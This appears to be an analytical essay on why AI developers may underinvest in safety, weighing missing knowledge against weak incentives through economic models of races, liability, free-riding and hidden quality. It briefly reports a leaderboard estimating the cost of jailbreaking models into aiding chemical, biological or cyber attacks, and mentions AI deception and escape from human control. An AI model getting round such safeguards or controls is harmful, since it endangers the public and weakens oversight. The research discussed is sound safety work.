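*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes how FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, estimated what an attacker would have to pay to jailbreak each of four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The costs differed more than a hundredfold. None of FAR.AI's attacks succeeded against Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found no universal jailbreak (a method that works on many different requests) for either model below an estimated $14,000. This result counts against the simplest form of the knowledge explanation,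 because an outside group could show that two companies had much stronger safeguards than two of their competitors. A developer with weak safeguards in mid-2026 could not reasonably say that nobody knew how to build better ones.

But to work out k from the cost of an attack, a company would need to know how many people want to cause serious harm, how many of them a price of $14,000 would deter, how much the model would help the rest, and how many would turn to a different model. Nobody has good figures for these.

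Bengio and colleagues reach a similarly mixed judgement about safeguards in general. They rate filters on a model's inputs and outputs as very effective at reducing accidents and misuse, and find some promise in removing dangerous material from training data. They report that attacks on safeguards succeed less often than before, though still fairly often. Their main complaint is that evidence from real use is limited. Developers vary widely in what they share about their safeguards, and the lack of incident reporting and monitoring makes it hard to judge how much current practices reduce risk.

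Companies know a fair amount about how well a safeguard blocks a request but very little about how much harm this prevents. They also know less about some harms than others. A developer can hire people to attack its filters, but simulating a future model's attempt to escape human control is much harder.

### What would you do with the time?

Amodei applies the knowledge argument to time instead of money. He writes that people who called for a slowdown in 2023 could not answer the question "what would you do with the extra time?" The models of that period could not act coherently in the world or carry out significant deception or cyberattacks. He compares studying their alignment (how well their behaviour matches what people intend) to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He finds today's models far more informative and now wants companies to slow down. He thinks an extra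 year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

In the model's terms, Amodei claims that k was close to zero in 2023 and is much higher now. This would justify low spending on some kinds of safety research then and much higher spending today. It also means a company could not have solved the problem early by spending more, because the systems it needed to study did not exist.

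The comparison with bacteria is persuasive for research on deception by autonomous systems, which is hard to study in models that can barely deceive. It works less well for safety as a whole, because in 2023 developers could already have improved the security of their models, built ways to report incidents and agreed on standards for outside testing. The best-known call for a pause, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute in March 2023, proposed using the time to write shared safety protocols. Even if crude, these protocols could have given companies some practice before the stakes rose.

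Amodei also has an interest in the answer. If a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little, then Anthropic sacrificed little safety by continuing to build. That doesn't make him wrong, and his conclusion is now costly for his own company. He also doesn't rely on missing knowledge alone. He warns that commercial incentives can spur a "race to the bottom", and he wants companies to coordinate so that none loses a commercial advantage by slowing down. If ignorance were the only obstacle, each company would slow down on its own once it learned how to use the time.

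### Effort moves to what can be measured

Poor measurement can also reduce safety work inside a company whose leaders and staff sincerely want more of it. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained the mechanism, now called the multitask problem, in 1991. If an employer wants a worker to do two things but can measure only one, paying for that one leads the worker to do more of it and less of the other. The standard example is a school that pays teachers for their pupils' test scores and gets less teaching of anything the test leaves out.

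A small example shows the mechanism. An engineer splits her effort between a model's performance, e1, and its safety, e2. She cares about both equally and gets a personal satisfaction worth 3 from each unit of either. Effort is tiring, and work on one task makes work on the other more tiring. Her total cost of effort is

½·e1² + ½·e2² + ½·e1·e2

Her employer can measure performance but not safety, so it offers a bonus B for each unit of performance. She keeps working on each task until another unit would cost her as much as it brings her:

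- performance: e1 + ½·e2 = 3 + B
- safety: e2 + ½·e1 = 3

| Bonus for performance (B) | Effort on performance | Effort on safety |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | 6 | 0 |

With no bonus, she does two units of work on performance and two on safety. A bonus of 1.5 doubles her performance work and halves her safety work, and a bonus of 3 ends her safety work. She cares about safety as much as before, but performance work now takes up the energy she would have spent on it.

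Holmström and Milgrom concluded that an employer may do best to weaken the bonus for the task it can measure, or even to pay a flat salary. AI companies would find this hard because they can track revenue, user numbers and scores on capability tests almost continuously, and investors and rivals watch the same figures. The problem can also arise within safety work. A team whose managers count refused requests will get better at refusals but may neglect a harm that nobody has a test for.

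The multitask problem arises only when the two tasks compete. If work on safety makes work on performance easier, as training a model to follow instructions often does, a bonus for performance can increase both. The argument is therefore strongest for safety work that has no commercial use.

### Companies often spend under uncertainty

One objection is that companies often spend heavily under uncertainty. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never reach the market, yet drug companies keep paying for trials. If they can invest at those odds, it isn't clear why AI developers should wait for better measurements to invest in safety.

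The usual reply is that a drug company learns after some years whether its drug works, because trials compare patients who took it with patients who did not. An AI developer that prevents a disaster sees nothing happen, which is also what it would have seen if there had been no danger, so it learns little from its spending on safety. This difference is real, but it doesn't settle whether knowledge or incentives are missing, because drug companies have had strong incentives to measure well. Drug trials are rigorous partly because regulators require them before a drug can be sold, and partly because a successful drug earns a great deal of money.

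Ignorance can even be a reason to spend more. Suppose a company thinks the chance of disaster is most likely 1%, but sees a one-in-ten possibility that it is really 20%. Expected harm depends on the average, which is 2.9%. With the other numbers from the worked example, the company should spend $4.0 billion, compared with $1.8 billion if it were sure of the 1%. Companies sometimes reason this way. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

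Doubt about remedies is different, because this kind of missing knowledge does lower spending. Suppose the danger is known to be 2%, but the remedy is equally likely to have a k of 0.5 or to do nothing. The best level of spending then falls from $3.2 billion to $1.8 billion. Spending less is sensible here because there is an even chance that the money would be wasted.

The same company should, however, be eager to find out whether the remedy works. If it could learn this for certain from a test, it would spend $3.2 billion on a good remedy and nothing on a useless one. Its expected total cost, including the remaining harm, would fall from about $8.8 billion to $7.6 billion, so it should be willing to pay up to $1.2 billion for the test alone.

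Missing knowledge can therefore explain why a company spends little on remedies it doubts, but it explains less well why a company would also spend little on finding out which remedies work. A company that does both must either believe that research could not answer the question or expect to gain too little from the answer.

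## The case that companies gain too little from investing

A company may spend little on remedies, and little on finding out which ones work, because it has too little to gain from either. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, then at OpenAI, made an early case for this view in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They argued that competition could lead AI companies to underinvest in safety. Customers, courts and regulators normally give companies reasons to make safe products, but Askell and her colleagues thought all three incentives were weaker for AI than for other industries.

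The argument applies even if executives aren't reckless. Askell and colleagues believed that many AI companies would prefer to take less risk than competition allows. They assumed that companies care only about profit just to study a kind of worst case, and the economic models in this section mostly make the same simplification.

### Harm that falls on outsiders

Askell and colleagues illustrate externalities with Volkswagen's 2018 recall of over 8,000 cars for a possible brake fault. A driver whose brakes fail can buy another brand next time, but a pedestrian hit by the same car can't respond that way because they aren't the company's customer.

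AI companies have an incentive to fix errors that bother their customers. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, observes that chatbots are adopted more slowly for high-stakes work, such as core banking, because they invent facts, so a developer that solved this problem would gain a large advantage. Companies gain no such advantage from reducing catastrophic risks, because disasters are rare and customers can't tell whether a product has become less likely to cause one. Trout also cites a survey in which 70% of machine learning researchers wanted society to prioritize safety research more. Fewer of them chose "much more" when the examples of safety research included everyday problems such as biased decisions. He infers that catastrophic risks are especially neglected, but this is weak evidence about companies, since the survey didn't cover their budgets.

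A company that bears only part of the harm from a risky system can still release it at the right time for society, because it also receives only part of the benefit. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) works out when this happens for a company with no rivals. Suppose an early release would bring the company $10 billion in profit and its customers another $20 billion in value. If the system proves unsafe, the company pays $100 billion in damages and other people suffer $200 billion of uncompensated harm. The company receives a third of the benefit and bears a third of the harm, so its choice to release or wait is also the best one for society.

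Even with this offset, the company's safety budget is still too small when b is a third. The offset depends on the two shares being equal. If the company bore 5% of the harm and received a third of the benefit, it would also release too early.

### Liability stops at what the company is worth

Courts can make a company pay for some of the harm it causes, but only up to what the company is worth. If a company worth $1.75 trillion (somewhat more than Sacra's valuation of Anthropic) caused $5 trillion of harm with its system, it could pay for at most 35% of that harm, even if every victim sued and every court ordered full compensation. Its share of harm borne, b, could therefore not exceed 0.35.

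The limit applies to every kind of loss, because shareholders can lose only what their shares are worth. If customers leave after the disaster and the company's value halves, the victims can collect at most $875 billion. The owners' total loss is still $1.75 trillion, or 35% of the harm.

The earlier worked example had an expected harm of $10 billion, taken here as a 0.2% chance of a $5 trillion disaster. With equally effective remedies, a company with a b of 0.35 would spend $1.1 billion on safety instead of the $3.2 billion that would be right for everyone affected. If investigators could trace only half of such disasters to the company responsible, b would fall to 0.175 and the company would spend nothing.

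The limit also removes any reason for the company to make a very large disaster smaller. An emergency system that reduced the harm from $5 trillion to $2 trillion would save other people $3 trillion but save the company nothing, because the company would lose everything in either case.

This mechanism has weakened as AI companies have grown. When Trout wrote in 2025, investors valued Anthropic at about $60 billion, or 1.2% of the harm in this example. Baker's $400 billion company bore 8% of the harm from an accident of the same size and spent 38% of what society would want. If it were worth $1.75 trillion, it would spend 74%.

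Trout doubts that limited liability is the main problem even for smaller companies. He thinks the heads of OpenAI and xAI would not act much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash in case of an accident. He chose $20 billion as the most that commercial insurers could cover, which is only 0.4% of the harm in the $5 trillion disaster above. Still, his suspicion that something else matters more to these companies is plausible, and he suggests that it is the race for market share.

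### Research that rivals can copy

Free-riding can hold back safety research. Suppose a method for detecting deception in models costs $300 million to develop and would save each of five developers $100 million in expected losses. The industry would save $500 million, but no single developer would pay $300 million to save $100 million.

Trout thinks the problem is serious for some safety research and mild for the rest. Companies have put a lot of work into refining training based on human ratings, which helps sales. Exploratory research, such as the search for systems whose safety can be proved mathematically, has large upfront costs and may produce nothing for years. If it succeeds, the results are mostly ideas, which spread more easily than machines or buildings.

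Yet AI companies do publish safety research, and one reason may be that they suffer from each other's accidents. Suppose that in the example above, each rival's use of the method also saves the discoverer $50 million by making a scandal that would frighten everyone's customers less likely. With four rivals using it, the discoverer gains $100 million directly and $200 million indirectly, just enough to cover the method's cost. Each developer would still prefer that another one paid, so all five may wait for someone else to do the research.

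### Races in which being first pays most

Safety work takes time as well as money, and delay is expensive if the first company to release a product keeps most of the market. Choi and colleagues give several reasons why this may happen in AI. Early users supply data that improve the product. A company with the best model can use it to build the next one faster. An AI assistant that has learned someone's habits is also hard to replace.

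In a simple example, two evenly matched developers compete for a market worth $1 trillion to the winner. If both are careful, or both cut corners, each has a 50% chance of winning. If only one cuts corners, it has a 70% chance. Each developer that cuts corners also adds ten percentage points to the chance of a disaster that wipes out the market and both companies. The table shows what one developer can expect to earn.

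| | Rival is careful | Rival cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| Developer is careful | $500 billion | $270 billion |
| Developer cuts corners | $630 billion | $400 billion |

Cutting corners pays each developer more whatever its rival does, so both cut corners and expect $400 billion each. Each would expect $500 billion if they could trust each other to be careful.

People inside the industry describe their situation similarly. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, describes each company and country as under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI development. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace. The signatories include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Leo Gao of OpenAI added that "no individual actor is willing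 to stop unilaterally".

These people know the industry well, but they also have a reason to blame competition, since doing so excuses their employers. The statement doesn't measure the pressure or mention safety budgets. It also says the world lacks the technical tools to set a deliberate pace, which is partly a problem of missing knowledge.

In its registration statement, Anthropic warns investors that its precautions could slow it relative to its rivals. The warning shows that Anthropic regards caution as a possible commercial disadvantage, but it doesn't show how large that disadvantage is. Companies list many risks in these documents, partly because investors may sue over one they left out.

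Being first may matter less than the companies think. Askell and colleagues point out that late entrants to a market can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and some studies find that late entrants often do better. Choi and colleagues find that competition can even make companies too slow. In their model, two companies each decide whether to release a system now or test it privately and perhaps release it later. A release shows whether the system is safe, and a rival with similar technology learns from it too. When private tests are poor, each company may wait for the other to take the risk. When the danger is high enough, neither releases early, whether they compete or cooperate.

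### How the number of developers affects risk

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies companies racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that can do a wide range of cognitive tasks at or above human level. Each company divides limited resources between speed, which raises its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which makes a catastrophe less likely. When one company reaches AGI, the result is either a large prize for that company or a catastrophe that hurts every company, including those that did not cause it.

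They find that when more companies share the same total resources, each devotes a larger fraction to speed. AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe.

A stripped-down race, much simpler than theirs, shows why. Let each of N identical companies put a fraction x of its resources into speed and the rest into safety. A company's chance of winning is its share of the industry's total spending on speed, and the chance that the winner causes a catastrophe is equal to the winner's own x. A catastrophe leaves every company with nothing. A company that chooses x while its rivals' speed spending adds up to R expects to receive this fraction of the prize:

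x·(1 − x) / (x + R)

To find its best choice, set the slope of this expression to zero. Since the companies are identical, they all choose the same x, so R equals (N − 1)·x. The solution is

x = (N − 1) / (2N − 1)

With two companies, each puts 33% of its resources into speed, and the chance of catastrophe is 33%. That chance rises to 40% with three companies and 47% with ten. The companies would all do better if they agreed to put very little into speed, because their chances of winning would stay equal and catastrophe would become unlikely. But a company that broke the agreement could then win almost every time.

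Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that once the number of companies passes a critical level, they all keep racing even though whichever one reaches AGI can expect a loss. Suppose reaching AGI is equally likely to earn the winner $100 billion or to cause a catastrophe that costs every company $150 billion. The winner can then expect to lose $25 billion, but a company that drops out can expect to lose $75 billion if a rival reaches AGI, so it would still rather be the winner. Dziuda told UChicago Harris that a company races "because other firms are racing".

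Giving each company more resources always speeds up the arrival of AGI, but the effect on risk depends on the number of companies. Below the critical number, extra resources make a catastrophe less likely, and above it they make one more likely. This conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that speed and safety compete for the same resources, because a race would not discourage safety work that customers want, such as instruction training.

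A company in a race has two reasons to hurry: it bears only part of the danger it creates, and it might win the prize. Gan (2026) tries to separate the effects of these reasons in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, which models three developers during the period in which AI goes from automating programming to surpassing human scientists in every field. In the model, racing developers get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If they all followed the rule that maximizes their joint payoff, they would take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would be about 4%.

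If Gan removes the contest for the prize before the other force, over 90% of the gap in risk closes. That share depends on the order because the two forces strengthen each other. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65% of the gap. This falls to 44% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%.

These percentages assume that developers race at a certain speed and know how dangerous this is. Impatience and the harm to others cannot fully explain that speed, so Gan sets the pull of the prize at whatever strength makes up the difference. If developers underestimate the danger for lack of knowledge, a much weaker pull could explain the same speed. The 75% figure comes from an illustrative scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, not from data.

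The model is more useful for comparing remedies. If a regulator made every developer put 25% of its computing power into safety, instead of the assumed 5%, but left them free to race, the modeled chance of catastrophe would fall only from 75% to about 54%. Slowing development reduces the risk far more, because safety in the model depends mostly on knowledge that accumulates with time.

### When competition increases safety spending

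Tsoy's study of one AI provider and the competing firms that build on its technology reaches a different result about competition. Tsoy uses the example of travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice. The moves come in this order:

1. The provider decides how much safety training to give its model.
2. Each firm bargains with the provider over the fee for using it.
3. Each firm decides how much safety training to add for its own product.
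4. The firms decide how much to sell, and the market sets their prices.

The firms bear all the losses from accidents, through fines or damaged reputations, and the provider bears none directly. More training data makes accidents rarer, but each additional batch helps less than the last. Training by the provider suits the firms' products less well than training on the firms' own data.

The firms spend more on safety than would maximize the industry's total profit. A travel agency with fewer chatbot accidents has lower costs, so it can expand and take customers from its rivals. Because the rivals lose those customers, the industry as a whole gains much less than the agency does. By Tsoy's formulas, with five firms whose products are moderately similar (0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1), a reduction in accident costs is worth about 2.3 times as much to the firm that makes it as to the industry. If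 doubling the training data halves the accident rate, each firm aims for about 53% more safety training than would be best for their joint profit.

The provider has the opposite problem, because its fees capture only part of the gain from its training. Suppose it charges a subscription and has as much bargaining power as the firms, so it gets half the gain. Suppose also that the firms benefit in proportion to the square root of the data, so additional training loses value fairly quickly. As long as the firms still do some training of their own, the provider does only about a quarter of the safety training that would be best for the industry. The firms make up the difference, so the final products are no less safe, but the industry pays more than it needs to. The firms would be willing to pay the provider to do more, but this doesn't happen because each firm negotiates separately.

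Even in this model, more competition doesn't always increase safety. It gives firms a stronger reason to outdo each other, but it also lowers their profits, which can reduce total investment.

The two models describe different competitors and different harms. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues study rivalry between AI developers, while Tsoy's main analysis has only one developer and studies rivalry between its customers. Tsoy covers only everyday errors. The firm responsible pays for them and can gain or lose business over them, so no firm in his model can pass the harm from a disaster on to the rest of the world. He also assumes that safety training never delays a release or makes the model less useful.

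Both models could therefore be right about the same company. The company could respond to competition by stopping its chatbot from giving bad advice, yet neglect research on keeping future systems under human control. This fits Trout's expectation that competition handles frequent product failures well and rare disasters badly.

### A catastrophe would also ruin the developer

One objection to the incentive explanation is that an AI developer's leaders already have a powerful reason to prevent a catastrophe that would wipe out their company along with everyone else.

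Companies do have a reason to invest in safety, but their own potential loss is small compared with the harm to others. Jones calculates that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each American, which is more than a year's economic output per person. For about 340 million Americans, the total is $34 trillion. A company worth $1.75 trillion that faces the same 1% risk of ruin stands to lose $17.5 billion on average, about one two-thousandth as much. Including the risk to the lives of 5,000 employees, valued at the same rate, would raise the company's average loss by only 3%.

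In the model of a company's choice, if remedies were as effective as in the worked example, this company would spend $4.3 billion on safety and leave a 0.11% chance of disaster. The best amount for society would be $19.5 billion, which would reduce the chance to less than one in a million. Real remedies would probably stop being this effective before the chance fell that low. Even so, fear of ruin can lead a company to spend a lot on safety and still leave far too much risk.

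Rivalry weakens the fear further. In the table of two developers, a disaster already destroys both companies, and they cut corners anyway. With the same odds of winning, they would keep cutting corners until each one's haste added about 29 percentage points to the chance of disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes the same incentive in a well-known 2016 model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, where a disaster leaves every competitor with nothing, yet each still has a reason to cut safety to improve its chance of winning.

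*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a "cancellation effect", in which greater danger does not stop a race. A company that expects the same catastrophe whether or not it races has no reason to consider the danger when choosing. But the danger cancels out completely only if the company's behaviour doesn't affect it, and a leading developer that slows down probably reduces the risk somewhat.

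Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, find conditions under which the risk of a shared disaster does restrain companies. In their model, two firms keep improving their technology until each decides to stop for good. More advanced technology carries a greater chance of a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits, and the danger disappears only when both have stopped. If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, the race ends after a limited time. Each firm knows that if it stops, its rival will soon stop too, because the rival will no longer have anyone to compete against.

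The result changes if a firm learns only after a delay that its rival has stopped, because each firm then wants the other to stop first. Both may race until disaster is certain if the delays are long enough, or if each strongly suspects that the other will never stop. Fudenberg and Koh quote two chief executives who seem to be in this position. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was asked whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too. He answered, "I think so." Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world but said that an enforceable agreement was very hard to reach.

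Even in the best case, a firm in this model considers only its own profits. Roughly, it keeps developing as long as another month would raise its future profits by a larger percentage than that month's chance of disaster. It would accept a 2% chance of disaster for 3% more profit. A society that also counted everyone else's lives would stop much sooner.

The philosopher Toby Ord is more optimistic. His unpublished article *AI races* argues that developers are unlikely to end up with very low levels of safety, since all of them have better options. They could draw lots to decide who leaves the race, or agree to publish their safety research. Rational competitors would look for such a deal, as Ord says, but most of these deals require a company to trust its rivals or check what they are doing. A company that lost the draw would have to give up a market worth perhaps a trillion dollars, and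 it is hard to see what would make it keep its promise.

The risk of a catastrophe that would harm everyone also restrains only the companies that believe in it. Trout notes that the developer willing to build the most powerful system fastest probably underestimates the danger the most. A race can therefore put the least worried company in the lead, even if most of its competitors are cautious.

### The race to the top

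Another reply is that caution can benefit a company, because talented people and customers prefer responsible companies. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls this the "Race to the Top". He writes that many recruits joined Anthropic because of a particular responsible practice, and that he asks them to give this reason to the companies they turned down. He reports that after a few candidates do so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He sometimes sees a similar effect with customers and the media.

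In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent money on personnel at an annual rate of $6.3 billion. If a reputation for safety let the company hire equally good people for 5% less (an invented figure), it would save about $315 million a year. That could pay for a good deal of safety research, and the company would save the money whether or not the research ever prevented a disaster. The model of a company's choice leaves out this kind of reward because it includes only one private benefit of safety spending, a smaller expected loss.

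However, recruits can respond only to safety efforts they can see or hear about, such as a published policy or a well-known research team. A company that wants to attract them has less reason to pay for dull or secret work, even if that work reduces risk more. Rivals that copy a practice may also copy only its visible parts.

Amodei's only evidence is his own experience, and he has an interest in the conclusion because it helps justify his company's existence. He doesn't name the practices or estimate how much rivals spent on them. He admits that the race to the bottom is "very real" and that his strategy involves a tension. A company can do more to influence other companies to improve safety when it leads the industry, but a leader also speeds up the whole field. A reputation for safety that attracts the best researchers may therefore make dangerous capabilities arrive sooner.

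Reputation is also partly shared between companies. Trout compares AI with nuclear power, where the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania damaged the entire American industry. Customers find it easier to judge an industry than the safety of each company in it, so a careful AI developer could lose customers because of a careless rival's accident, and a careless developer can benefit from the trust that careful ones have earned. Nuclear operators already had strong reasons to protect their common reputation before 1979, but they set up a body to inspect one another's plants only after the accident, when they concluded that they were "hostages of each other".

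## How the two causes feed each other, and how to tell them apart

Customers judge the AI industry as a whole partly because they cannot tell how safe each company's product is. This poor measurement can weaken a company's incentive to make its own product safer. When incentives are weak, there may be nobody willing to pay for better measurement, so a company may end up with both problems even if it started with only one.

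### When buyers cannot tell which product is safer

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) uses second-hand cars to explain how hidden quality can destroy a market. Sellers know whether a car is good or a lemon (American slang for a bad car), but buyers don't, so both kinds sell for the same price. Owners of good cars keep them because that price is too low. This lowers the average quality of the cars for sale, so buyers offer even less.

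In his numerical example, nobody trades. To put it in dollars, suppose cars are worth between $0 and $20,000 to their owners, spread evenly, and 50% more to buyers. At a price of $10,000, only owners who value their cars at less than that will sell. Those cars are worth an average of $5,000 to their owners and $7,500 to buyers, so no buyer will pay $10,000. The same thing happens at every other price, even though every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner.

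AI developers could face a similar problem. Suppose businesses would pay $100 a month per user for an assistant they knew to be safe and $60 for one they knew to be risky. The safe assistant costs $75 to provide, including $25 of safety work, and the risky one costs $50. Buyers who can't tell them apart offer the average value of the assistants on the market.

| What buyers can tell | Price of safe product | Price of risky product | Profit on safe product | Profit on risky product |
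|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which products are safe | $100 | $60 | $25 | $10 |
| Only that half are safe | $80 | $80 | $5 | $30 |
| Only that a quarter are safe | $70 | $70 | −$5 | $20 |
| Only that almost none are safe | $60 | $60 | −$15 | $10 |

Safety work is profitable when buyers can see how safe each product is. If they can't, a developer that drops its safety work saves $25 and barely lowers the average safety across developers, so the price hardly changes. Its rivals have the same incentive, and once they all drop their safety work, they each earn $10 per user instead of $25.

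The developers in this example know exactly how safe their products are, but buyers don't, and that is enough to remove the reward for safety. This makes it an incentive problem, even though a better measure of safety could solve it. But a measure would help only with the kinds of safety that buyers want. If the harm falls on outsiders, a well-informed buyer may still choose the cheaper product.

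In *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) tested how buyers behave in such a market. They asked 330 people to make 30 decisions about skin images, loan applications and hotel reviews. For each decision, participants could answer themselves or pass the question to one of ten AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%. Some participants saw only the systems' names. Others also saw an accuracy score, but a third of the bad systems scored as well as the good ones. When six of the ten systems were bad, choosing one with a high score raised the chance of getting a good system from 40% to 67%.

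The scores helped participants enough to offset a doubling in the number of bad systems, so even an imperfect measure can be valuable to buyers. A group of 30 people who could see exactly which systems were good still delegated only about 58% of their decisions and lost around 20% of what they could have earned. The experiment had fixed prices and no real sellers, so it can't show whether good sellers would leave the market. It also tested accuracy, and participants learned after every decision whether the answer was right, which is feedback nobody gets about a rare disaster.

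In theory, safe developers could solve the problem by publishing their test results. If tests were cheap and buyers could verify the results, the safest developer would publish first. The next safest would then publish to avoid being mistaken for a less safe one, and so on until only the least safe developer had not published. Erlei and colleagues point out that this often fails in practice because sellers pick flattering results to publish, delay bad ones or make the information hard to understand.

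A guarantee can reassure buyers who can't measure a product's safety, because a safer seller expects to pay out less and so is more willing to offer one. Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, report that some AI providers have offered customers unlimited indemnities (promises to cover the customers' losses) to keep up sales. But such a promise doesn't protect outsiders, and no company can honour it after a disaster that costs more than the company is worth. Tomei and colleagues would also like developers to disclose risks in a standard format, so that investors, insurers and buyers could favour safer companies. This could plausibly work for risks that somebody has already learned to measure.

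### Somebody has to pay for measurement

Good tests cost money, and whoever develops one has trouble charging everyone who benefits. In *The Benchmark Ceiling*, Esposito and Zhang (2026) apply this argument to benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. They focus on capability tests, but the economics are similar for safety tests.

As models improve, a benchmark needs harder questions to distinguish between them, and fewer experts can write such questions. Models beat human scores on SuperGLUE, a well-known language benchmark, within 18 months of its release. So the cost of a useful test keeps rising, while its producer captures only part of the test's value. If that value grows with the square root of the money spent, a producer that captures 20% of it would do best for itself by spending only 4% of the amount that would be best for society.

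A developer can pay an outside auditor instead, but customers have reason to doubt an auditor whose income depends on the company it inspects. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that developers can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of outside assessments that use confidential information. It calls for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. Without another way to pay them, a careful developer could buy an honest audit and still fail to convince its customers.

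A company with weak incentives also has little use for the knowledge. In the earlier example, a company that was unsure whether its remedy worked would pay up to $1.2 billion to find out if it bore all of the harm. If it bore 30%, it would pay only up to about $95 million. If it bore 20% or less, it would pay nothing, because it wouldn't buy the remedy even if it knew that the remedy worked.

At 30%, everyone together would still gain about $1.3 billion from the test, because a good result would lead the company to spend $0.8 billion on a remedy it would otherwise reject. Weak incentives can therefore reduce spending on research more sharply than they reduce spending on remedies. If a company knows little about its risks, weak incentives may be the cause.

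A developer may even prefer not to know. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) gives the example of an engineer who emails a supervisor about a possible danger in a design.

That email could later be used as evidence in court, so a company with no duty to keep such records has a reason to discourage them. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) reports that this happens in cyber insurance, where companies bury investigation findings to avoid creating evidence of negligence. The company that bears 30% of the harm is better off without the test if a bad result would add more than $95 million to its expected damages.

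People also avoid inconvenient facts when no lawyer is involved. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026) summarizes experiments in which people divide money with a stranger. Some use uncertainty about the stranger's share as an excuse to choose selfishly, which psychologists and economists call "moral wiggle room". The games involve small sums, so they are weak evidence about large companies. Frontier developers do publish many tests with embarrassing results, and a court may find a company negligent for failing to test.

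### Predictions that separate the explanations

Each problem can cause the other, so the two are easier to tell apart in cases where only one of them changes. Showing that companies know little about safety, or that customers pay little for it, isn't enough.

If knowledge is the constraint, better measures should raise safety spending even when the rewards and penalties stay the same. Funders of safety research should also run short of good projects before they run short of money. If incentives are the constraint, companies should leave cheap, proven remedies unused, and new liability or demands from buyers should raise spending on existing tools.

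| What changes or what to look for | If knowledge is the constraint | If incentives are the constraint | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| A better measure, with the same rewards and penalties | Spending rises or moves to better remedies | Little changes | A scandal at the same time, or buyers who see the measure too |
| Money for safety research | Good projects run out first | Money runs out first | A shortage of researchers, or funders with narrow tastes |
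| A cheap remedy that works | Companies adopt it | Many companies ignore it | Hidden costs, such as slower service |
| New liability or buyer demands, with the same tools | Little useful spending follows | Spending on existing tools rises | Spending on lawyers and paperwork |

New safety tests often appear at the same time as scandals. Suppose a chatbot's advice leads to a widely reported death, researchers publish a test for such advice, and developers then spend more on preventing it. Developers learned from the test what to fix, but the news also frightened their customers and regulators. A researcher could separate the two effects by studying a similar scandal with no new test, or companies that already had the test before the scandal.

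Even without a scandal, a public safety score can change a company's incentives because buyers can use it to choose the safer product. Showing the results only to the developer is therefore a cleaner test of whether it lacked knowledge. A company that changes what it does after seeing private results was probably missing knowledge, while one that acts only once the results are public probably knew enough already.

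Total spending can also mislead, because a company that discovers a more effective remedy may need to spend less. Companies facing a new law may also hire lawyers instead of safety engineers, and *Underwriting the Agent Economy* warns that those trying to limit their liability sometimes find lawyers more attractive. It therefore helps to check what the money buys as well as the total.

When companies leave a remedy unused, that seems to be good evidence of weak incentives, though the remedy may have drawbacks that outsiders overlook. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* identifies a gap between the secure systems for outside auditing that are possible and those that companies use. It also acknowledges some trade-offs between scrutiny, security and efficiency, so part of the gap could be sensible caution. *Frontier AI Auditing* treats the adoption of audits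 as partly a problem of incentives, and recommends that governments require audits when they buy AI for high-stakes uses.

A shortage of good research projects could also come from either missing knowledge or missing incentives. If nobody paid for safety research in the past, few people will have trained to do it. New funders would then find too few good applicants, even though weak past demand caused the shortage.

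Finally, fixing one problem may appear to fail because the other remains. Suppose the company in the earlier example bears 10% of the harm and believes its remedy is half as effective as it really is. It spends nothing on safety. It still spends nothing if it learns the truth about the remedy, or if a new law raises its share of the harm to 30% but it learns nothing. With both changes, it spends $0.8 billion. Someone who saw only one change could easily blame the wrong cause.

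### Does money have to wait for knowledge?

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) examines whether it makes sense to delay large safety research budgets until somebody finds out which research works. Its model has one AI developer and a regulator, and covers the same 18-month period as Gan's model of racing developers. The catastrophe in the model is a permanent loss of human control over AI.

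At full speed, the developer uses 50% of its growing computing power for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% for serving customers. For comparison, Gan cites Anthropic's estimate, based on rough labels, that safety took about 6% of its research computing in one week of 2026. The regulator can change the split to reduce the chance of catastrophe, but it must limit the services that customers lose and may not delay any capability by more than 12 months.

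Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, S, which multiplies the danger at any level of capability by exp(−S). If the developer devotes a share s of its computing power to safety, S grows each month by

0.086 × (½ + ½·√(s / 5%))

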